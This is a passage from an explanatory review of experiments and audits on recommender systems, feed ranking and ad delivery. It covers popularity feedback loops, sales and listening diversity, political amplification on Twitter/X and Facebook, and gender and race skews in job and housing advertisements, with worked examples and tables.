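By either measure, recommending a film more than doubled the chance that a user watched it. The share of this increase due to exposure alone is less certain. It is almost half by the first measure but only a tenth by the second, which the researchers prefer. The recommended films also got extra exposure on the home page, so some of the effect the researchers attribute to information may come from users seeing a film repeatedly.

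Other evidence suggests that information matters. Recommending a film made users 4.5 percentage points more likely to open its details page, from a base of 1.2%, while asking about it in the survey made no difference. When users had been very unsure, recommendations also moved their expected ratings towards the website's predictions. In a version of the study titled *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information has the stronger influence, particularly on less experienced users.

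Recommending a film increased viewing less when the user was unsure about its quality, and users were less sure about less popular films. A place among the top picks may therefore attract more viewers to a well-known film than to an obscure one, even if the website predicts the same rating for both. If so, two groups of creators given equal exposure would not necessarily get equal audiences. The users were volunteers who had each rated more than 100 films, so people who watch fewer films may respond differently.

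### Early luck in eight parallel markets

The MovieLens experiment measured how individuals respond to recommendations. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) examined how such responses build on each other by letting each person's choices affect what the next person saw. The experiment's website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly young Americans, could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

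The website randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in these worlds also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world's list put the most downloaded songs at the top. The sorted list created a feedback loop, because downloads determined rank and rank affected downloads. This was not personalization, since everyone in a world saw the same counts.

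Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the eight worlds:

| | Random order | Most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient for downloads | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |

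In the second experiment, the Gini coefficient for the independent group was only 0.19.

A lead was hard to overturn in the sorted worlds because far fewer people listened to the less popular songs. People downloaded about 40% of the songs they listened to. At that rate, if 50 of 100 visitors listened to the top song and five listened to a middling one, the top song would gain about 20 downloads and the middling song two. Even if all five listeners downloaded the middling song, it would gain only five.

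The worlds began with the same songs and similar people, but a song could succeed in one and fail in another. Some variation would occur by chance even if nobody influenced anyone else. To measure how much, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and compared each song's share of downloads. The shares differed more between worlds than between the halves, so visible popularity had magnified chance differences. Appeal still mattered, since songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

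According to the supplement to the 2006 paper, inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, stayed fairly stable as more people took part. This is more like a Pólya urn, where early draws matter most and the shares then settle, than a loop in which one song's share eventually grows to 100%. But with only 700 people in each world, a slow drift would be hard to detect.

The first experiment isolates the effect of the download counts, because the order of the songs was random for everyone. In the second, the counts and the order changed together, so it can't separate imitation from the advantage of a high position. Comparing the two experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one, because participants were not randomly assigned to the first or second experiment. In the first, 36% of participants were female, compared with 74% in the second.

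Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older and more international than the earlier participants. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but different songs benefited. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier sorted worlds. With the new participants it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. The way a service displays popularity can affect how far the most popular songs lead, and the audience affects which songs those are. If a service's early users come mostly from one group, that group's favourites might get a lasting advantage.

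*Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the true popularity ranking of songs and let 12,207 people listen to and download them. The false ranking became self-fulfilling for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

### More variety for each person, less for the market

Music Lab measured concentration across the market, but a recommender can affect the variety of each person's choices differently. Suppose four shoppers each buy two items from a shop that sells products A, B, C and D:

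| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Products per person | Total sales of A, B, C, D | Gini coefficient for total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | A, A | B, B | C, C | D, D | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Shared habits | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

If recommendations move the shoppers from separate to shared habits, they produce the diversity paradox that appeared in the Amazon simulations. The makers of C and D lose all their sales even though every shopper has tried something new. If the shoppers begin with shared habits and the recommender finds a different favourite for each of them, individual purchases become narrower and total sales become more even.

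Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed that the diversity paradox could occur in a model. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this with real customers. For two weeks in August 2013, a large North American retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors to its Canadian website into three groups. About 77% of visitors were in the group that saw no recommendations. The other two groups saw a panel of recommendations on each product page. One group's panel was based on what people who viewed the product also viewed, and the other's on what people who bought it also bought.

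Visitors who were shown recommendations made about 5% more purchases per person. Their combined purchases were also more concentrated on popular product categories, and the increase was larger when the recommendations were based on purchases instead of views. Both increases were statistically significant. Each person's purchases did not become less varied, and may have become slightly more varied. The researchers also examined which products people bought together and found that recommendations led customers to explore new categories, but similar customers explored the same ones.

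The evidence on total sales is much stronger than the evidence on individual variety, because most buyers bought only one item during the trial. A person with one purchase has the same Gini coefficient whichever product they bought, so for most buyers this measure could not show any change in variety. A trial lasting several months would record more purchases per buyer.

Niche products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained more. For example, if sales of hits rise from 900 to 1,080 and sales of niche products from 100 to 110, the niche share falls from 10% to 9.2%. A niche seller who needs a certain number of sales to stay in business is better off, even though the recommender has widened the gap in market share. The trial didn't compare sellers by gender or other traits, so this comparison of niche and popular products is the closest it comes to measuring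 a disparity between creators.

### A different result for podcasts

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found almost the opposite pattern on Spotify. Their two-week trial in 2019 included 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic data. The other group got the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

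Personalization increased podcast streams by 29%, mainly because more people tried podcasts. To measure how varied each person's listening was, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ share(category) × ln(share(category))

Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to only one category and 0.69 for someone who splits their listening equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization. This comparison isn't fully randomized, because personalization also changed who listened. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have tried a podcast under either system, and found that these people's listening also became less varied.

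Meanwhile, listeners became more different from one another. The researchers compared each person's mix of categories with the group's average mix, and their measure of difference rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Listeners can become more different without market concentration falling. If four people each spend 75% of their listening time on comedy and 25% on crime, comedy gets 75% of the total. It also gets 75% if three of them listen only to comedy and one listens only to crime, as long as everyone listens for the same amount of time. The measure is 0 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

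The two trials don't contradict each other as directly as their summaries suggest. The retailer's trial measured how concentrated sales were, while Spotify's measured how much listeners differed from one another. The baselines also differed. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personalized recommendations with popularity lists, which give everyone in the same demographic group the same ten podcasts. Personalization could easily make listening more diverse than those lists do but less diverse than organic listening.

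The Spotify trial also offers some evidence on whether recommendations change what people seek out. In parts of the app outside the home screen, such as search and the user's library, people in the personalized group played 10% more podcasts. Among those who played any there, variety was 3% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may affect preferences. But the recommended row disappeared as soon as someone played a podcast, so a person who liked the first episode might have found the second through the library. Comparing only podcasts that had never appeared in a person's recommendations would better test whether tastes had changed.

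### When both groups train the same model

The retail and podcast trials lasted only two weeks, and most of the retailer's visitors came only once, so people's responses had little time to affect later recommendations. On Spotify, responses could not affect recommendations at all, because the researchers fixed the recommendations before the trial began.

The retailer retrained its models every three days on data from the whole website. Customers without recommendations made 76% of the purchases during the trial, and those with purchase-based recommendations made only 13%. The models also used data from the 60 days before the trial. If a recommendation panel shifted its own group's purchases towards popular products, the other data would have diluted that shift in the next retraining. The trial is good evidence that recommendations made sales more concentrated, but it didn't measure how much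 further concentration would have grown if everyone had used them.

The earlier model with two equally appealing groups of songs shows how large this error could be. Suppose k is 2 and group A starts with 60% of logged clicks. In a trial, half the listeners get personalized recommendations, and the other half get random ones, which divide their clicks evenly between A and B. Each round, the service retrains on only the latest clicks. These are A's shares of clicks among listeners with personalized recommendations:

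| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from those listeners only | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Clicks from both halves | 69% | 69% | 68% |

When both halves of the trial share data, the gap looks stable because the random half provides exploration for the personalized half. If the company then gave everyone personalized recommendations, the random half's balancing clicks would disappear and A would come to dominate the recommendations.

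Shared training can also hide a difference when both halves of the users get personalized recommendations. If a company tests a new ranking method that favours popular songs more strongly than the old one, those songs may gain in both halves because both methods learn from the same listening data.

Music Lab avoided this problem because each world had its own download counts. A company could similarly train a separate model on each group's data alone. But each model would then have less data, which can itself change how concentrated the recommendations are. The company would therefore need to give the models equal amounts of data and make the groups large enough for the results to resemble those of the full service.

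## Experiments on social media feeds

On social media, a change in ranking can affect what users post and which accounts they follow, and so change which posts are available for their feeds, whereas a shop's recommendations hardly affect which products exist over a few weeks. Most experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

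### How weights shift exposure

Social media companies want people to keep using their services, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too broad to determine which post to show someone next. Feeds such as X's therefore use the weighted score of predicted actions described earlier. Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, published some of its weights that year. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that the system predicted ten actions in all, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

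The table applies the published weights for likes and replies to two invented posts, and assumes a weight of 10 for lingering.

| | Holiday photo | Political provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of lingering for two minutes | 1% | 1% |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.268 | 0.520 |
| Score if a reply counts 1 | 0.205 | 0.145 |

The provocation ranks first as long as the weight on a reply is above 3.4, so cutting that weight from 13.5 to 4 would leave these two posts in the same order, while cutting it further to 3 would reverse them. The threshold differs for other pairs of posts, so across a whole network each cut would move some exposure from posts people argue with to posts they like.

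A rare action can dominate the score if its weight is large. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that replies made up only 6.8% of all likes, reposts and replies in a small sample of X users in 2024. With the 2023 weights, those replies would contribute between half and two thirds of the total score from the three actions, depending on the split between likes and reposts.

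Whose posts gain depends on both the weights and the predicted probabilities, which come from users' recorded behaviour. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* notes that Twitter's 2023 release left out the data and many of the model's details. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that the data matter much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same behaviour usually act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Researchers therefore have to measure what people see to find out who gains.

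### Twitter's users without ranking

When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left out a random 1% of its users, who continued to get tweets in time order. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They calculated

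amplification = (share of ranked users reached / share of unranked users reached) − 1

where a set of tweets reaches a user who sees at least one of them. An amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the tweets' reach.

They applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking increased the reach of the largest mainstream right-wing party more than that of its left-wing counterpart. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The largest gaps were in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. In Canada, ranking therefore raised the Conservatives' reach by 87% relative to the Liberals'. Whether that widened or narrowed the gap between the parties depends on which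 had the larger reach in a chronological feed, which amplification figures don't measure.

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no significant association with party. A party can still be amplified more than its rival, even if its individual politicians aren't, because its total reach depends on how much their audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach 10 people in a chronological feed and 20 in a ranked one, an amplification of 100%. If both always reach the same people, the party's reach also doubles, from 10 to 20. But if they reach the same 10 people in the chronological feed and two separate groups of 20 in the ranked one, the party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%.

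The study found no sign that ranking favoured the political extremes. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. For American news sources, the results depended on whose ratings of political bias the researchers used.

These figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because users with unranked feeds still saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had found and shared. Twitter had also used comparisons between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under test kept changing. Although the groups had been separate for four years, the published results cover less than five months, too short a time to tell whether the gap between parties was growing. That period was also well before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

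### Engagement and stated preferences

Ranking for engagement shows people more of what they reply to, but people also reply to posts they dislike. Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about every tweet. Because they collected both sets for each user at the same time, differences between users cannot explain the results.

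The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the time-ordered ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied among time-ordered tweets.

| Users' answers about the tweets | Ranked minus time order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
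| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the time-ordered feed. The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Changing the objective can therefore reduce one skew and increase another. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a real service might find more civil posts by political opponents.

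Epstein and colleagues suggest how a mismatch between users' values and the values that ranking amplifies could reinforce itself. They labelled posts on X by the values they expressed, such as tradition or caring, and asked 715 Americans about their own values. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that ranking amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went slightly more to posts that didn't. If X gives replies a large weight, a user who argues with such a post will get more like it and may argue with those too.

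This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers analysed 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test. X could run one by giving replies a lower weight for randomly chosen users and checking whether the gap between those users' values and their feeds shrinks over time.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly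 80% more after it. A feedback loop might have caused this growth, but so might the election result. Participants' posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly between the feeds, which is evidence against a loop that works through changes in their behaviour.

### Exposure and belief

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and 16 other academics ran them with researchers at Meta, which owns both services (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In one trial, they showed some consenting users posts in chronological order for three months, while others kept the ranked feed.

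IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, reports that people switched to time-ordered feeds spent much less time on both services. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, political content rose by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by about 69%, while uncivil content fell. Facebook's ranking had therefore shown people less political and untrustworthy content than time order did, contrary to what critics of ranking would expect. The effect of an engagement objective depends on the service, the weights and any other rules that engineers add.

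The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes, including polarization. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, note similar null results from related Meta trials that removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. In their own trial, however, five alternative rankings, taken together, reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The trial used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of randomly chosen users for up to six months, and its final sample had 9,386 people.

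Ranking can have a large effect on exposure and no effect on attitudes. Exposure matters to creators and newspapers because it brings readers and income. A reader's beliefs change only if they notice a post, find it convincing and don't hear enough to the contrary elsewhere. Someone who reads 10% more posts from one party may think exactly as before, even though that party's politicians have gained an audience and the service has logged more clicks on their posts. A study of attitudes therefore can't establish whether ranking widens gaps between creators.

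### Accounts that people keep following

The Meta trials took ranking away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested introducing ranking to people who had used a time-ordered feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or time-ordered feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The trial was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the time-ordered one.

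Some participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The categories in the table overlap, since a post by an activist can also be conservative.

| Share of posts | Time order | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
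| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

These differences would matter more to the accounts that post than to a typical reader. Conservative posts were about a fifth more common in the ranked feed once the researchers adjusted for differences between users, but someone who reads 30 posts in a session would see less than one extra. News outlets lost more than half of their share of the feed.

The researchers also listed the accounts that each of 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. These lists can be used to check for a feedback loop in which ranking leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts then appear in their later feeds.

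| Feed before the trial | Feed during the trial | Followed a conservative account at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Time order | Time order | 8.0% |
| Time order | Ranked | 11.7% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 9.8% |
| Ranked | Time order | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on made users more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists, while turning it off had no significant effect. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the ranked feed leads users to follow accounts that they keep following after it is turned off. However, the trial did not turn ranking on and then off for any user, so this conclusion combines results from two groups. The increase occurred among users who had started with a feed in time order, while the evidence of persistence comes from users who had started with ranking and may have found their accounts in other ways.

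Other data from the trial offer stronger evidence of a loop. The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could also see the time-ordered feeds of people who had switched to ranking. Conservative accounts' share of posts in those feeds was nine percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the time-ordered feeds of people who had never switched. Ranking had changed which accounts people followed, which in turn changed their unranked feeds. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most participants had not started with time order. The trial also didn't measure whether X's models promoted conservative posts more strongly after training on the new behaviour.

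Researchers could directly test whether the effects of ranking persist by turning ranking on for people who use chronological feeds, turning it off again for a random half, and recording everyone's follow lists each week.

Attitudes showed the same asymmetry. On an index of views about policy and current events, people who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while people who switched away from it did not move measurably. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other one. If people keep following the accounts they found through ranking, that could explain why removing ranking had no detectable effect on attitudes on Meta's platforms. Alternatively, people who choose a time-ordered feed may react differently to ranking. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the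 asymmetry, but the groups may differ in personality or other ways the survey didn't cover.

### Time order is not neutral

Nearly all these results use a chronological feed as the baseline. This is practical because it involves no predictions and X users can choose it, but it gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts.

Suppose someone follows a newspaper that posts 19 times a day and a friend who posts once. In time order, the newspaper fills 95% of the feed. If a ranked feed gives each half, the newspaper's exposure is 47% lower than in time order, but unchanged from a baseline that gives every followed account an equal share. This may explain some of the drop in news outlets' share on X, since many of them post all day. Researchers could check by adding a third feed made up of one random post from each account a person follows. If news outlets still did worse in the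 ranked feed than in this one, posting frequency could not explain the whole drop.

The comparison also mixes two changes, because a ranked feed on X reorders the posts of followed accounts and adds posts from other accounts. Either change can increase a politician's reach. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only which posts from followed accounts appeared in the ranked feed.

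Ranking also affects time-ordered feeds because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people tend to follow accounts they come across in the ranked feed. Over time, this makes the two feeds more alike, so comparing them understates the total effect of ranking. This was less of a problem for Twitter's unranked group because its members had never had a ranked feed, although they still saw what other users chose to write and share.

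### Creators adapt to ranking

Ranking may also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what will spread from the messages that ranking rewards, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Some creators do try to learn the rules. When X released new ranking code in January 2026, VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* offered businesses five strategies for using it. Someone who believes a reply counts as much as 27 likes has a good reason to end a post with a provocative question.

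It is harder to show that such incentives have changed what people post overall. Juliane Lischka and Marcel Garz looked for an effect in the posts of 37 German news outlets over 54 months from January 2013, a period that included Twitter's switch from chronological order to ranking. Clickbait on Twitter was already growing before the switch, and neither the testing of ranking in 2015 nor its introduction in 2016 was associated with an increase. News outlets have reputations to protect and may respond less than individual creators, so the result doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere.

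The feed experiments could hardly have detected creators adapting to a new ranking. If researchers give a few thousand people a different feed, a creator with a million followers still reaches almost all of them through the usual ranking and has no reason to write differently. This is one reason Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would reduce polarization more if a company adopted them for everyone. In the Bluesky trial, seeing an engagement-ranked feed didn't noticeably change how people posted, but the trial didn't vary how widely participants' own posts spread, so this result doesn't settle whether people adapt their posts to the ranking.

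An experiment on whether creators adapt to ranking would have to vary creators' rewards instead of readers' feeds. For example, a company could choose creators at random, ignore replies when ranking their posts for all their followers, and compare their posts over the following months with those of other creators. Creators copy each other's successful posts, so the change could also affect the comparison group. The company would get a more reliable result by changing the weight given to replies for whole countries or language communities at once.

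## Audits of who is shown job and housing advertisements

Advertisers on social media pay to show their advertisements and can choose an audience. An employer might ask Facebook to show a job advertisement to adults of any gender across a whole state. Facebook then decides which of those adults see it, a step called delivery. If the advertisement reaches mostly men, women miss a chance to apply, and they are unlikely to find out because they can't see what Facebook left out of their feeds.

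Critics first focused on targeting, the earlier step, in which the advertiser picks the audience. In October 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as gender and race, which is illegal in the United States. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the feature, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). A ban on discriminatory targeting doesn't control delivery, and Ali, Korolova and colleagues argue in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that it may make delivery matter more, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to Facebook.

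### How an advertisement for everyone reaches mostly one group

Each time Facebook has space to show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Facebook's documentation, which Ali and colleagues quote, says that the winner has the highest "total value", a combination of the bid, the estimated chance of a response, and the advertisement's quality and relevance. A simple version would be

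total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Suppose an employer bids $10 per click and its advertisement has a quality score of zero. The system predicts that 1.1% of men and 0.9% of women who see the advertisement will click. Showing it to a man is worth 11 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 9 cents. If the best competing advertisement is always worth 10 cents, the employer wins every auction for a man and none for a woman.

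Real competitors' values vary from one auction to the next. The table is based on the assumptions that these values follow a bell curve around 10 cents and that equal numbers of men and women are online.

| Standard deviation of competing values | Auctions won for men | Auctions won for women | Men's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 cent | 84% | 16% | 84% |
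| 2 cents | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 cents | 58% | 42% | 58% |

If the service showed the advertisement in proportion to the predicted chance of a click, men would make up 55% of the audience. The auction can raise that share to 84% even when the predictions are accurate. The effect is largest when competing advertisements have similar values, because a small difference then decides most auctions.

### Running several advertisements at once

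Outside researchers have difficulty showing that the delivery system causes a skew. An earlier study found that Google showed fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as female. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) explains that the earlier study's method couldn't separate the effect of Google's algorithm from the effects of competing advertisers and users' activity.

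Ali and colleagues dealt with this by running several advertisements of their own at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and comparing who saw each one. If 60% of the people online are men, two advertisements that both reach an audience of 60% men show no skew relative to each other. If one reaches 80% men and the other 40%, neither the targeting nor the mix of people online can explain the difference, because both were the same for the two advertisements.

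Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people they had reached, but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's reports on where people saw an advertisement. About 10% of deliveries were outside the chosen areas, so the race of those viewers remained unknown.

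The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for housing advertisements also differed by race, but hardly by gender. White people made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses for sale. The researchers ran each housing advertisement twice, swapping which areas supplied the white and Black voters, to account for possible differences between cities in the kinds of home people wanted.

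These figures describe the researchers' own advertisements. Another lumber company's advertisement, with different text and pictures, might reach a different audience.

### A skew that comes before the clicks

Ali and colleagues promoted a bodybuilding website and a cosmetics website to the same kind of audience. Men made up over 75% of the people reached by the bodybuilding advertisement, and women made up over 90% of those reached by the cosmetics one. The difference was there from the start of delivery, so it did not begin with the system responding to chance differences in how often men and women clicked early in the campaign.

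The picture had the largest effect on the share of men who saw each advertisement. With a blank picture and no text, the audiences for the two advertisements were 48% and 40% men, and they probably differed because Facebook could still read the web addresses. Adding text or a headline made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the large gap.

The researchers then made ten photographs 98% transparent, five of them stereotypically of interest to men and five to women. Facebook users saw only white squares. When the target audience was all adults in the United States, men still made up about 60% of the people shown the masculine pictures and about 45% of those shown the feminine ones, much the same as with the visible versions. People can't have reacted differently to photographs they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond.

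In another test, the researchers swapped the bodybuilding and cosmetics pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender balance of the two audiences had almost reversed, although neither men's nor women's click rates had changed significantly.

The skew could therefore arise without clicks on the researchers' own advertisements. If a feedback loop was involved, it probably worked through older data, such as clicks on earlier advertisements with similar pictures. The experiments are consistent with that explanation, but outsiders can't see what data Facebook used to train its models.

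### Do women simply cost more to reach?

A skew can also arise when the system predicts the same response from everyone. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advertisement promoting careers in science and technology that was explicitly meant to be gender neutral. Fewer women than men saw it. They attribute this to other advertisers bidding more for younger women, which leads an algorithm that looks for the cheapest views to show the advertisement to more men. A Lazaridis Institute summary of the study gives the most sought-after ages as 25 to 34. Ali and colleagues note that women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did, so a lower predicted response from women is unlikely to explain the skew.

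Suppose that, in a simple auction, a job advertisement is worth 10 cents whoever sees it. Competing advertisements average 10 cents for a man and 11 cents for a woman, with a standard deviation of 1 cent. The employer wins 50% of auctions for men and 16% for women, so men are 76% of the audience. If the employer raises the bid by a fifth, making the advertisement worth 12 cents, it wins 98% of auctions for men and 84% for women, and men's share of the audience falls to 54%.

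Ali and colleagues tested Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. This supports the explanation and means that an employer with a small budget can reach fewer women without intending to.

However, prices can't explain most of the differences between the job advertisements, because the advertisements all faced the same competition. Prices can still cause some differences, because an advertisement with a better quality score is worth more for every viewer and so wins more of the expensive auctions. In the example, two advertisements worth 10 and 12 cents to show would reach 76% and 54% men, even though the system expects men and women to respond equally to each. But if women are the expensive group, high prices can only shift an audience towards men, so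 they can't explain why the cashier advertisements reached 85% women.

The two explanations also imply different things about the feedback loop. If women see fewer job advertisements because cosmetics companies outbid employers, retraining on clicks wouldn't necessarily widen the gap. The gap would widen if competing advertisers raised their bids for women further, even if people responded to job advertisements the same way as before.

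### Jobs with similar qualifications

A company could defend the lumber and cashier results by arguing that its system finds qualified people and that more men have experience in lumber work. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. Imana and colleagues therefore compared pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but were at companies, or in industries, with different proportions of women.

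| Job | Employer expected to attract more men | Employer expected to attract more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all employees are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 18% of sales jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of sales jobs at jewellers) |

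Someone who can deliver pizza can usually deliver groceries too, so if Facebook showed the Instacart advertisement to relatively more women than the Domino's advertisement, a difference in qualifications would be unlikely to explain it.

In February 2021, the researchers ran each pair of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn with three different audiences, and asked both services to find people likely to respond. On Facebook, all nine trials showed a statistically significant gender difference in the direction of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine trials reached statistical significance, by a small margin and in the opposite direction from the one expected. If there were no real skew, the chance of at least one false positive in nine trials would be 37%.

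The LinkedIn trials could have missed a modest skew. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, by including only men from some counties and only women from others. LinkedIn also hides the location when very few people in a county see an advertisement. In one trial with delivery jobs, this left 474 views for Domino's, 49% of them by women, and 426 for Instacart, 54% by women. With so few views, the gap would have had to reach about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The Facebook differences for sales jobs were much clearer, at least 11 times the standard error, when a significant result requires about two.

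The audit by Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart advertisement and less likely to click on a Domino's one, in which case Facebook's predictions could be correct. The audit therefore shows that qualifications don't fully explain the skew, but not that the predictions are inaccurate. Imana and colleagues argue that a difference in interest isn't a difference in ability to do the job, so it may not justify unequal delivery even if unequal delivery brings in more clicks.

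An employer's choice of advertising objective can add to the skew. When the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of finding likely applicants, the gender gap narrowed for all three kinds of job, but it remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each. The broader objective may therefore help employers reach a more balanced audience, though Facebook's own delivery choices still produced a gap.

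### Tests in Europe, India and South Africa

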